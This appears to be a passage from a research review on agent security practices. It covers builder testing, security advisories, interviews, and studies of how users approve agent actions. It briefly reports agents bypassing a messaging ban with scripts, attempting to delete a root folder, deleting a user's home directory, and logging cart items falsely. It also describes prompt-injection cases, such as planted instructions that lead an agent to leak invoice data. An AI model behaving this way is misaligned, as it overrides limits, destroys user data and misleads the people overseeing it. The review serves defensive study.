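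Builders have a good reason for this, because a tool should give the same answer each time and a test can check for exactly that answer, whereas a model may word a correct reply in many ways. Builders often handle this variation by checking only that a reply contains an expected item, or by replacing the model with a stand-in. Few used methods designed for variable output, such as the testing library DeepEval, which appeared in around 1% of tests.

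The count somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because one test that runs 500 customer emails through the agent may count the same as one that checks a date format. Even so, 1% is very little. Suppose the shop's programmers reword the refund policy in the agent's instructions, and the agent starts offering refunds for lamps that customers just dislike. The refund tool still works, so all of its tests pass. The same thing can happen when the model provider updates the model, even if the shop changes nothing. Hasan and colleagues recommend prompt regression testing, in which builders rerun a fixed set of inputs after every such change and compare the results.

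This finding is compatible with the low coverage that Xiong and colleagues measured. Builders write most of their tests for the predictable parts of an agent, but those parts contain a lot of code, and much of it is untested.

### Loops, lost memory and version conflicts

For *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 8,710 GitHub discussions from 1,575 agent projects, used GPT-4 to summarise them, and sorted the summaries into problems with logic, tools, performance and versions. In the paper's results, connecting to tools and outside services accounts for 25.6% of the problems, version conflicts for just over 25%, tasks that fail to end properly for 21.6%, and performance, mainly slow responses and lost memory, for 16%. The paper's introduction gives different percentages for the same problems, so all of these figures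 are best treated as rough. They also describe what people post about, which may differ from what most often goes wrong.

Tasks that fail to end are a problem particular to agents. In about 8% of cases, an agent kept calling a tool or another agent until the system cut it off, and most of these loops arose where the agent used an outside tool. For example, if the shop's order system returned an error, the support agent might look up order 4417 repeatedly, and the shop would pay for every call to the model. A limit on the number of steps ends such a loop whatever the model does. The programmers can test the limit with a stand-in model that always makes the same request.

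In the most-starred quarter of projects, 96% used two or more agent frameworks. Each framework brings in other packages, any of which could conflict with another or carry malicious code, as LiteLLM briefly did. A lock file helps with both problems.

Attacks are not among the study's four categories. Builders may rarely discuss attacks in public, or attacks may not have fit the categories.

### Security advisories by project

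A security advisory is a public notice about a flaw in a piece of software. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, counted advisories as part of a survey of 53 agent projects. The survey appears in OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* and uses GitHub data from April 2026, according to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* lists the five highest counts:

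| Project | What it is | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow platform | 57 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's programming agent | 22 |
| AutoGPT | Platform for autonomous agents | 15 |
| Dify | Platform for building AI applications | 13 |
| Roo Code | Programming agent | 11 |

This list doesn't show which projects are least secure, because an advisory appears only after someone has found a flaw and the maintainers or others have published it. More people look for flaws in popular projects, and they have had more time to find them in older ones. n8n is both popular and relatively old, with about 183,000 stars, six years of development and more than 570 releases, according to Cyber Security News. It has only recently adapted to agents, so some of its 57 advisories may be unrelated to agents.

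The results from HarnessTester also suggest caution about judging agents by their security advisories. Roo Code has the fifth-highest number of advisories, yet its tests were the second most thorough among the ten agents that Xiong and colleagues studied. Only one of the 88 new bugs that HarnessTester found received a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known security flaw. Most of the others were probably not security flaws, but a builder who read only security advisories would not learn about them.

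When choosing between projects, a builder will learn more from how serious the flaws were and how quickly the maintainers fixed them. The fixes can be hard to keep up with. Seven of the 53 projects released new versions at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours. A builder who waits three days before installing new releases would be about nine releases behind on that project.

### What public code leaves out

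Studies of code can show that a safeguard exists more easily than they can show that it works. Dai and colleagues report that Browser Use has tests that the harness filters sensitive values out of the results of agent actions. Xiong and colleagues found that the same project could still write a secret into its saved history, because the code that removes secrets did not check nested lists. The developers confirmed and fixed the bug, but a study that counts safeguards would have recorded the same result before and after the fix.

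Some safeguards also don't appear in the code. Replit's separation of development and production databases, for instance, might exist only in the settings of a cloud service. A repository may also contain no record of human evaluation, and Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that 74% of the production agents they studied depended mainly on it.

The counts involve judgement. Dai and colleagues used a language model to help find and summarise the relevant files, then checked the candidates by hand. They did not measure how often two reviewers would independently give the same file the same label. Small differences between categories are therefore unreliable, though the gap between 87.3% and 5.1% is too large for this to matter much.

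Public projects may also differ from the private agents that companies run. A large company may have a security team and private attack tests, while a small one may have neither, and no outside programmers reading its code. Many of the 157 projects are programming agents, and many of those run on the user's own computer, where the user can watch what they do. A support agent reads mail from strangers and spends its owner's money, so its builder needs tests against hostile text more than most of these projects do.

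## What builders say in interviews and surveys

Code can show which safeguards a project has, but researchers who want to know why builders chose them have to ask. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the interviewed teams and the 86 survey responses about agents already in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip any question, so most of the survey figures rest on far fewer than 86 answers:

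| Finding | Share | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most about ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| Its main users are the organisation's own employees | 52% | 67 |
| People check its outputs as part of evaluation | 74% | 31 |
| "Core technical performance" is the top challenge | 38% | 29 |
| It retrieves confidential or sensitive data | 69% | About 29 |
| The team uses no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 (interviews) |

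The 74% figure, for example, is 23 of 31 respondents. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. The researchers recruited through professional networks, industry events and a Berkeley online course, so their respondents probably follow developments in agents more closely than the average builder does.

### Short runs and fixed workflows

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams mapped out their agent's tasks in advance. One agent that handles insurance claims always looks up the coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each task but not which tasks to do.

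Most agents in the survey also worked in short runs, and 47% ran fewer than five steps before a person intervened. Short runs give errors less room to build up, but they don't necessarily stop an attack. The shop's support agent needs only three tool calls to pay the fraudulent $4,500 refund. For security, whether a person intervenes before the payment matters more than how many steps the agent has taken.

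The researchers conclude that reliability is the top challenge in building agents. In the survey, 11 of 29 respondents put "core technical performance" first, but that category also includes speed, scalability and computing resources. The interviews support the conclusion better. Seven teams described gaps in their evaluations, and five described mistakes that became more common as tasks grew more complex.

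These results cannot show that short runs and fixed workflows made the agents succeed, because the main analysis leaves out agents that never reached a pilot. Some abandoned agents may have been just as restricted.

The ten-step figure may also be out of date. The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and newer models can work for longer without help. Codex, for example, can make hundreds of tool calls in a turn. The researchers advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

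### Deciding whether an agent works

In the study's survey, 74% of teams used human evaluation, 52% had a model judge the outputs, and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could select several methods, so the 74% figure doesn't show that those teams' agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", as the abstract says. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review its work. On some of these teams, the judge rated its confidence in each answer, and experts reviewed the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

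Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs). They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the agent. Some worked in regulated fields with no public data, where collecting and labelling data for a test set can take months. Others had customers whose tools and needs differed too much for one benchmark to fit. When an AI agent handles insurance tasks, its mistakes may also come to light only weeks later, when an insurer delays a patient's approval.

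Builders of programming agents seem to start on evaluation much earlier. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 builders of software engineering agents at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 more. They found that teams increasingly define how they will evaluate an agent before they build it, and use the results to decide what to change next. One interviewee's organisation built benchmarks for "almost every feature". Evaluation is easier for programming agents because a team can often run the code an agent writes to see if it works.

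But 18 of the 20 interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether their agent's output was good. They described several problems:

- *Existing tests can reject good work.* Teams use old tests because they have them, even when the criteria are out of date. Suppose the shop tests its agent against past decisions by staff, and one of those was to refuse a refund for a lamp that came late. If the shop has since begun refunding late deliveries, an agent that follows the new policy will fail the test.
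- *Scores vary between runs.* The same agent can score differently on the same tests, so a team can't easily tell a bad change from bad luck.
- *Benchmarks wear out.* One interviewee said that builders optimise for public benchmarks so heavily that the scores stop being informative within about three months.
- *Good evaluation is expensive.* Teams have to recreate realistic working conditions and pay for every model call, which can make it unaffordable to test each change fully.

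Builders who define evaluations early still have to keep checking them, because a team that trusts an outdated test will steadily make its agent worse.

### When the provider changes the model

Interviewees also told Lyu and colleagues that a provider's model update could improve or damage their whole system, even if they hadn't changed their code, prompts or tools.

Switching to a better model can also cause problems, because builders write workarounds for the old model's weaknesses. For example, the shop might have made its harness look up the order before every reply because an older model often failed to. If a newer model reliably does this itself, every lookup would happen twice. The researchers suggest keeping such workarounds separate from the parts of the harness that will stay useful. The shop's refund cap is one of those parts because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

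*Measuring Agents in Production* found similar problems a year earlier. One team kept old models running next to new ones because its prompts and evaluations fitted the old ones. Most teams also avoided training models on their own data, partly because they would have to repeat the work after each upgrade. Similarly, a builder who relies on a model's trained resistance to injections needs to retest it whenever the model changes.

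### What builders fear

The teams interviewed in 2025 put correctness before security. The survey's ranking of challenges can't confirm this, because a single category covered security, testing and integration with older systems. A respondent who ranked that category second may have been thinking only of testing or integration.

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM about risks. All of them had worked on the risks of an agent with human users. The most common concern was inaccuracy, which 19 raised. Sixteen worried about actions that nobody could explain or trace, 14 about agents leaking personal or proprietary information, and ten about harm to the tools and systems an agent connects to. Eight feared that the agent would break its own rules, and three that an outsider would gain access to it.

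Some of these categories mix attacks with accidents. The ten developers who worried about connected systems included people who feared that the agent would cause damage by itself. One said that a cybersecurity team had flagged their agent for trying to find and delete the computer's root folder, which contains everything else. So the counts don't show how many developers feared prompt injection. One who worked on a banking agent did say that every step needed protection against it.

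The developers also ranked five risks and explained their choices. They tended to prioritize risks that threatened the quality of the agent's work, its adoption by users, or compliance with regulations. Some ranked a risk higher because they didn't know how to prevent it. One did this with leaks of proprietary data, saying that an agent can leak information in many unpredictable ways.

Prompt injection is more prominent in *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 20 people at eight companies that use MCP. Of the interviewees at internet companies, 80% named prompt injection and excessive permissions as the main security risks. Those at financial technology companies saw almost no risk from outside, because their systems avoid external connections. They may be overconfident,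 since an outsider's text can reach an internal agent through a forwarded document, and the LiteLLM attackers got in through a software package.

These figures are weak evidence of how common such views are, and neither study can support an estimate for builders in general. Eleven interviewees worked at internet companies, but 80% of 11 is 8.8, so it is unclear whom the percentage describes. Four of the 20 interviewees were business analysts who use MCP but don't build with it. The IBM study reports its counts more clearly, but it covers one company and recruited people for their experience in dealing with risks.

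### Whom they hold responsible

Agents often combine parts from several teams, and 15 of the 35 IBM developers described risks that they felt were not theirs to fix. One self-described "tech guy" said that regulatory concerns belonged to the organisation. Another had found a vulnerability in a tool that a different team maintained. That team did not consider it a priority, so the developer's own team had to work around it.

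The developers also disagreed about whether end users are responsible for an agent's mistakes. One called the agent just a tool and thought an office worker was to blame if it worked badly. Another said nobody should fire an employee for an agent's mistake. The second view is more reasonable when the employee could not have prevented the mistake. The shop's staff, for instance, cannot see white text in an email or change what the refund tool accepts.

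*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) presents the views of penetration testers rather than builders. It argues that developers often leave security to the model, through vague prompts, or to end users who can't fully judge the risks. An IBM developer admitted that their team had done something similar by adding a disclaimer to deal with a risk, and called this "a crappy solution". The penetration testers would rather give builders ready-made protections, such as a secure sandbox that they can add with a simple call, than expect every builder to become an expert in prompt injection.

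### Which defences they use

The teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* mostly secured their agents by limiting what the agents could do. Six of the 20 teams gave the agent read-only access, and three ran it in a sandbox or simulated environment. One put a layer of its own code between the agent and the production tools. Another gave the agent the same permissions as its user, but said agents could get around this limit when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

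Read-only access is a strong defence against unwanted changes if the agent's credentials enforce it. It would have protected Lemkin's database. But it does little to prevent leaks, and 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. EchoLeak required Copilot only to read internal documents and write an answer. Some teams sign contracts that forbid model providers from training on their data, but these contracts do nothing to stop an attacker.

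The researchers also note that many agents serve employees, whose organisation can supervise the agents and absorb their mistakes. About half the surveyed agents serve employees, but 15 of the 20 interviewed teams served outside business customers. An internal agent is still exposed to attack if it reads text written by outsiders.

At IBM, developers described the defences for one risk that their team had tried to reduce:

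- 15 of the 35 restricted the agent to set actions or response formats.
- 14 checked its work, often with another model.
- 11 filtered the data going in or out.
- 9 controlled which data and tools it could use.
- 8 narrowed its tools or the ways it could use them.
- 7 had users confirm or revise its actions.

The real numbers are probably higher, because each developer discussed only one risk in this part of the interview. One developer had a rule that the agent must never use a confidential sales database and Google Search together. The rule follows the same logic as Willison's "lethal trifecta", because the agent can't send the data out through a search if it never has both tools.

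Such a rule is only as strong as the code that enforces it. Lee and colleagues found that teams typically wrote their agents' policies into prompts, and one developer complained that the constraints "are not really constraints". Seventeen of the 35 participants worried that their defences were inconsistent, often because those defences relied on a model.

Few of the people Chen and colleagues interviewed reported active defences. Only 20% had something like a detector for prompt injection, and 30% of teams had detailed permissions for individual functions. Most of the other teams only distinguished administrators from regular users. With that setup in the shop, anyone who can use the agent to look up an order could also use it to pay a refund.

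Part of the reason is that protections have drawbacks. Twenty-two of the IBM developers said that protections added engineering work, and 12 said that protections made the agent less useful or accurate. One builder of programming agents told Lyu and colleagues that everyone knows the risks, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Another described an agent that spent almost an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a ban on broadcasting messages. In a third account, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory.

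Builders have reasons to make their products sound carefully built, especially when they are talking to colleagues, as the IBM developers partly were. Admissions like these are more credible than claims of good security because they make the speaker look worse. But each is a single account that nobody has checked, and it can't show how often such things happen.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins rather than interviewing builders. It found that researchers pay little attention to the defences practitioners use, and that the approaches researchers favour remain undeployed. The interviews are consistent with this, since builders mostly describe familiar restrictions and checks. Builders may therefore find less evidence for those measures than the amount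 of research on agent security suggests.

### How builders rate 12 practices

Lyu and colleagues drew 12 practices from their interviews and asked the survey respondents how effective each one was:

| Practice | Rated effective |
|---|---|
| Turn recurring project knowledge into reusable instructions | 83.8% |
| Have the agent ask a person when it lacks necessary knowledge | 83.5% |
| Enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt | 80.8% |
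| Evaluate in layers and keep updating the tests | 78.2% |
| Control costs, for example by testing on representative subsets | 75.3% |
| Decide how to check a task before assigning it | 75.0% |
| Give the agent information only as it needs it | 73.1% |
| Use results from production to judge the agent | 70.5% |
| Separate lasting parts of the harness from workarounds for weak models | 67.9% |
| Keep what is needed to regenerate code, not just the code itself | 67.1% |
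| Treat the amount of code produced as a warning sign, not a goal | 65.8% |
| Let AI maintain code that people don't understand | 53.9% |

With 80 respondents, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so the order of the top few means little. The ratings are also opinions, and nobody measured whether teams that follow a practice have fewer failures.

The third practice is the most important for security. It covers checks on tool calls, least privilege (giving each component only the access its task requires), sandboxes and human authorisation. About four in five respondents considered it effective, yet teams described in the interviews put off safeguards to avoid slowing the agent down. Builders who agree with these safeguards may still leave them out when they face a deadline.

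Some of the respondents may not have built an agent. The researchers recruited 55 of the 80 through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. They asked these people to describe an agent they had built and rejected answers that didn't show real experience, but someone could invent a convincing description. The Prolific group's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other 25 respondents. This is mildly reassuring, but a comparison with so few people could have missed a moderate difference.

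### Why code and interviews give different figures

Dai and colleagues found evaluations, benchmarks or attack tests in half of the 157 public projects they studied, whereas only a quarter of the teams interviewed in 2025 had a benchmark. Both figures could be right because the studies counted different things. Dai and colleagues counted any project whose code contained at least one of several kinds of evaluation, even if nobody had run it for months, while the interview study counted only teams that had a set of tasks with expected outputs. A team whose experts review hundreds of real answers every week would have no benchmark by this definition, and its code might contain no sign of the reviews.

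The two groups also built different kinds of agents. Nearly half of the public projects were programming agents, which builders can often test by running the code the agents write. Several of the interviewed teams worked in fields such as insurance and human resources, where a correct answer is harder to define and the data are private. Chance may also explain some of the gap. If five teams in a random sample of 20 have a benchmark, the share among all teams could plausibly be as high as 47%.

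The choice of participants made an even larger difference within *Measuring Agents in Production*. About 61% of survey respondents who answered the question used an outside framework to build their agent, but only three of the 20 interviewed teams did. Fifteen of those teams worked at large or well-established organisations, which are more likely to have engineers who can write their own framework. Some also had security policies that banned certain outside libraries. A small shop is probably more like the survey respondents and has more need to follow advice about lock files and package updates.

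The gap is even wider for approval steps. Dai and colleagues found some form of approval or authorisation in 92.6% of the projects whose agents could run commands on the host computer, but only seven of the 35 IBM developers mentioned having users confirm or revise actions. Dai and colleagues counted any approval mechanism they could find in the code, while each developer was discussing a single risk and may not have thought to mention a routine prompt.

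The two kinds of study have more similar findings on prompt injection. Only 5.1% of the public projects had tests for it or for similar attacks. Many of the people interviewed about MCP named it as a main risk, but few had a way to detect it, so lack of awareness probably doesn't fully explain the missing tests. The IBM developers' complaints about time, cost and unclear ownership suggest that many builders know about the problem but have not assigned anyone to test for it.

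## How research on builders differs from research on end users

Suppose the shop's support agent asks to refund $4,500 for a $45 lamp, and an employee clicks "Approve". Researchers who study builders would ask why the refund tool accepted that amount. They might have 40 programmers build the same support agent, then check how many limited each refund to what the customer had paid. Researchers who study end users would ask why the employee approved the request. They might show 40 support workers a dozen refund requests and count how many of the incorrect ones they approve.

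| | Research on builders | Research on end users |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Programmers and teams who make agents | People who use a finished agent, such as support staff |
| What researchers measure | Code, configuration and default settings | Clicks, decision times, trust and comprehension |
| How far one mistake spreads | To every refund the agent handles, in every shop that runs the same code | Usually to one refund |
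| Usual remedy | A better programming interface, a safer default or an automated test | A clearer warning or approval screen |

End users are easier to recruit than builders. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, collected 121 complete responses in two days by paying people $10 for a task that took about 11 minutes. Building even a simple agent takes much longer, and professional programmers expect higher pay. This is probably one reason experiments on agents so often test end users, even when a builder makes the important decision.

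Researchers can check a builder's work directly by sending the finished agent a request for a $4,500 refund. When they study end users, they also need to find out what people understood, because someone may reject a bad refund for the wrong reason. They often look at how people differ, too. For example, the user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) considered participants' demographics, their privacy concerns and the setting in which they would use an agent.

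In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) point out that a user who picks a bad password can suffer dire consequences, but a developer who forgets to hash and salt a password database can cause far larger problems. Hashing replaces each password with the result of a calculation that is hard to reverse, and salting adds random data first so that identical passwords give different results. In the shop, an employee who misreads a request loses the shop one refund, but a programmer who forgets the limit leaves every refund open to the same error.

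Whom researchers study can also narrow the remedies they consider. Someone who has watched staff approve wrong refunds will naturally propose a clearer approval screen. But if the refund tool blocked any refund larger than the customer's payment, staff would never have to judge the $4,500 request. Builders who read a study of end users should therefore ask whether people need to make that decision at all.

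### How researchers came to study developers

Usable security, the study of why people struggle with security tools, focused on ordinary users for more than a decade. In 2016, Green and Smith argued in *Developers are Not the Enemy!* that programmers needed the same attention. They complained that modern security practice had set the designers of security software against the developers who use it, instead of recognising developers' limitations. Their main example was cryptographic libraries, the ready-made code that programmers use to encrypt data. In an earlier talk, *Developers Are Users Too*, they had called for "developer safe" libraries, designed to make misuse less likely.

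*You Get Where You're Looking for* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2016) examined how the information sources developers consult affect the security of their code. *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), by the same group, reported a controlled experiment on cryptographic libraries with Python developers. Both papers treat insecure code as partly a problem with the materials programmers work from, which can be improved.

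Naiakshina and colleagues observed 20 computer science students writing code to store passwords. According to a summary of this research in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), students did not think the task required a secure solution unless the researchers prompted them. A field study with freelance developers had the same result, and the freelancers had an even wider range of misconceptions about secure storage. Developers who believed they were coding for a company also seldom stored passwords securely without a prompt.

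Twenty students are too few to estimate how many programmers would make this mistake. But the freelancers behaved the same way, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The frameworks may have contributed, because programmers had to opt in to secure storage. An application that stores passwords as plain text also appears to work, since users can still log in. Similarly, a refund tool without a limit works as long as customers are honest and the model reads the price correctly.

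The students are only partly comparable to agent builders. They hadn't thought of security, whereas many agent builders in recent interviews named the risks themselves and still hadn't dealt with them. A tool with limits on by default would probably help those builders more than a reminder.

### What people do when an agent asks for approval

Many builders rely on end users to catch an agent's mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask users to approve actions while the agent runs. They note that a single programming task can trigger dozens of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

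Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic figure, cited in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, was 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of them. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But they may reject a plan because they want something built differently, which has little to do with danger.

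A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who notices it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a study they knew only to be about coding. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the request appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

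People working on their own projects would probably do somewhat better than the testers, who had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual review works badly, because it published the result to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check. The drop from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall rate, because testers who got through 50 requests may have been working faster and less carefully from the start.

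Approval requests can also omit the facts that people need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor, an approved recipient, and nothing in the request looks wrong.

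They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer reviewed 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions:

| What the screen showed | Violating requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
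| The user's original instructions and a log of all the steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of what the action would do overall | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The overall statement added a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain could be due to chance. The plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, and the analysis was not registered in advance.

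The volunteers also had more reason to be suspicious than most employees do, because half of the requests they saw were bad. Even with the best screen, they approved about a quarter of the bad requests and took twice as long over each decision as people who saw only a short description. Staff in a busy workplace might not read the extra information.

A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, people used the existing display, and ten of the 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In the last study, a new display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully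 improve their accuracy. People who missed an error with the new display were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old one. With 12 participants, the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

One participant in the first study ordered a pizza and believed the agent's log, which showed three items added to the cart when the cart contained only two. The screens that Hossain and colleagues tested avoid this problem by using a separate record of what the agent did instead of the agent's own description.

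*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes similar problems in real use. It covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31 cases the user could not tell from the request what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. These reports cannot show how often approval works, because people rarely report a mistake they caught in time.

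### Designing an approval step

None of these studies tested refunds, so the shop cannot assume that its staff would approve the same share of bad requests. But the results are poor enough that the shop's programmers should expect staff to approve some, and design the rest of the agent accordingly.

Builders can start by asking staff for fewer decisions. If code handles all checks on refund amounts, staff need to decide only questions such as whether a customer's photograph shows a broken lamp. With five such cases a day instead of 200 routine refunds, staff have more time for each one.

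When the agent requests approval, the screen should show facts that the model cannot change. "Issue refund for order 4417?" gives an employee almost nothing to check. A better screen would take the price from the order database and show that the customer paid $45, that the proposed refund is $4,500, and that the reason comes from the customer's email.

The programmers should also limit the cost of a wrong approval. Suppose the staff receive 20 fraudulent requests in a month and approve 24.2% of them, as volunteers did with the best screen. The shop would pay about five of them and, at $4,500 each, lose almost $22,000. If code limited each refund to the $45 that the customer paid, the shop would lose about $220.

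Repeated approval is a poor reason for an agent to stop asking for permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond to agents' permission requests. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, and advise against treating them as evidence of a stable preference. If the support agent stopped asking for approval of a customer's refunds after five had been approved, a fraudster could make five small, believable claims and then a larger one.

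The shop's programmers could also test the approval step by putting a few wrong refunds into a test version of the system and counting how many the staff reject. They would learn much more from this than from the overall approval rate, although staff who know about the test may be unusually careful.

### When the end user is a programmer

A programmer who uses a coding agent is both an end user of that agent and a builder of the software it helps write. Suppose one of the shop's programmers uses a coding agent to improve the refund tool. The agent asks to install a package, and the programmer approves the request without checking the package. If the package is malicious, as two releases of LiteLLM were, it can steal passwords from the programmer's computer. It can also become part of the support agent and affect every customer.

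Programmers who check an agent's code may still miss what the agent did. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that an agent can delete data or read a secret without leaving any trace in the code it produces. They surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

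Developers were most careful about secrets and other sensitive files, which 21% often let the agent read without close review. They were least careful about access to the internet, outside services and connected tools, which 36% often allowed without close review. This is risky because these connections can bring in hostile text and carry private data out.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. People who use agents heavily may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Other differences between the groups could still explain it. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not use more safeguards, and they tended to approve more actions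 without close review.

Developers reported these habits themselves, and many people may not know how carefully they check. The researchers also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives some reason to doubt such self-assessments. In its experiment, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes subtly wrong. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the subtle defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it.

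Programmers have options that most end users lack. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four forms of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results. A programmer who sets controls in advance might put the coding agent in a sandbox, much as a builder would. A shop's support staff cannot do that with the shop's support agent.

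Studies of programmers who approve an agent's commands are research on end users, even though the participants write software for a living. These studies suggest that technical knowledge is not enough to make approval reliable, so builders should not expect better results from support staff. They do not show whether the same programmers would put a limit in a refund tool they were building.

### Whether users need controls of their own

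Builders cannot foresee everything users will want. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of an agent that may send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would frustrate someone who uses a specialist travel agency and be too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport. Wang and colleagues argue more broadly that people must take part in security decisions, because an agent's instructions rarely contain everything the user wants and only the user can supply the rest.

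This is a good reason to give users choices, but builders are still responsible for deciding which choices to offer, what the defaults are, and which limits nobody can remove. In the shop, managers could decide whether a customer must send a photograph before getting a refund, but they don't need a setting that lets the agent refund more than the customer paid.

Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent approval requests and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

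Yan tested whether people protect themselves better when they write their own rules. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. A second decided only on the actions that a model referred to them. The third wrote rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

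People who wrote rules stopped about 40% of unrequested actions, those who used the model stopped 54%, and those who approved every action stopped about 60%. After statistical correction, the difference between writing rules and approving every action remained significant, but the difference between writing rules and using the model did not.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which deferred those decisions until the assistant proposed an action. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked them about. They may have felt safer because they had already set rules, but the experiment could not test this. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a builder cannot judge a permission system by asking users whether they feel in control.

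Some of these approvals may have been sensible. The assistant asked 31 rule-writers whether it could call the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them agreed, as did 30 of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action individually. Yan counted the call as a failure because the task had not included it, but many people would welcome it, which supports letting users decide.

Reading private messages is harder to defend. With permission from either an approval or an "allow" rule, the assistant read the messages of 19 of the 35 people who wrote rules, compared with 12 of the 34 who were asked to approve each action. Yan extended recruitment for the rule-writing group alone, so assignment was not fully random, and some of the difference may reflect who joined later.

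A builder who offers rules could make the firm choices easier to use. For example, the shop's settings could block refunds to a new bank account by default and let a manager permit them, instead of asking an employee each time. Yan's experiment did not test such defaults.

### Whether guidance and defaults change what builders make

Researchers know much less about how to help agent builders than about how end users respond to requests. A limited literature search found no controlled experiment on whether guidance, safer defaults or policy tools lead human builders to make safer agents. One may exist, but builders should not assume that anyone has tested the advice they receive.

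Older software security had a similar gap. *Developers Need Support, Too* (2017) notes that most developers search the web for security advice, and examines whether the advice they find works in practice.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), the closest experiment on guidance, tested it on coding agents instead of people. The study compared 400 web applications that two agents had generated. An explicit security instruction in line with OWASP's guidance reduced reported security findings by about a third, with similar results for both agents.

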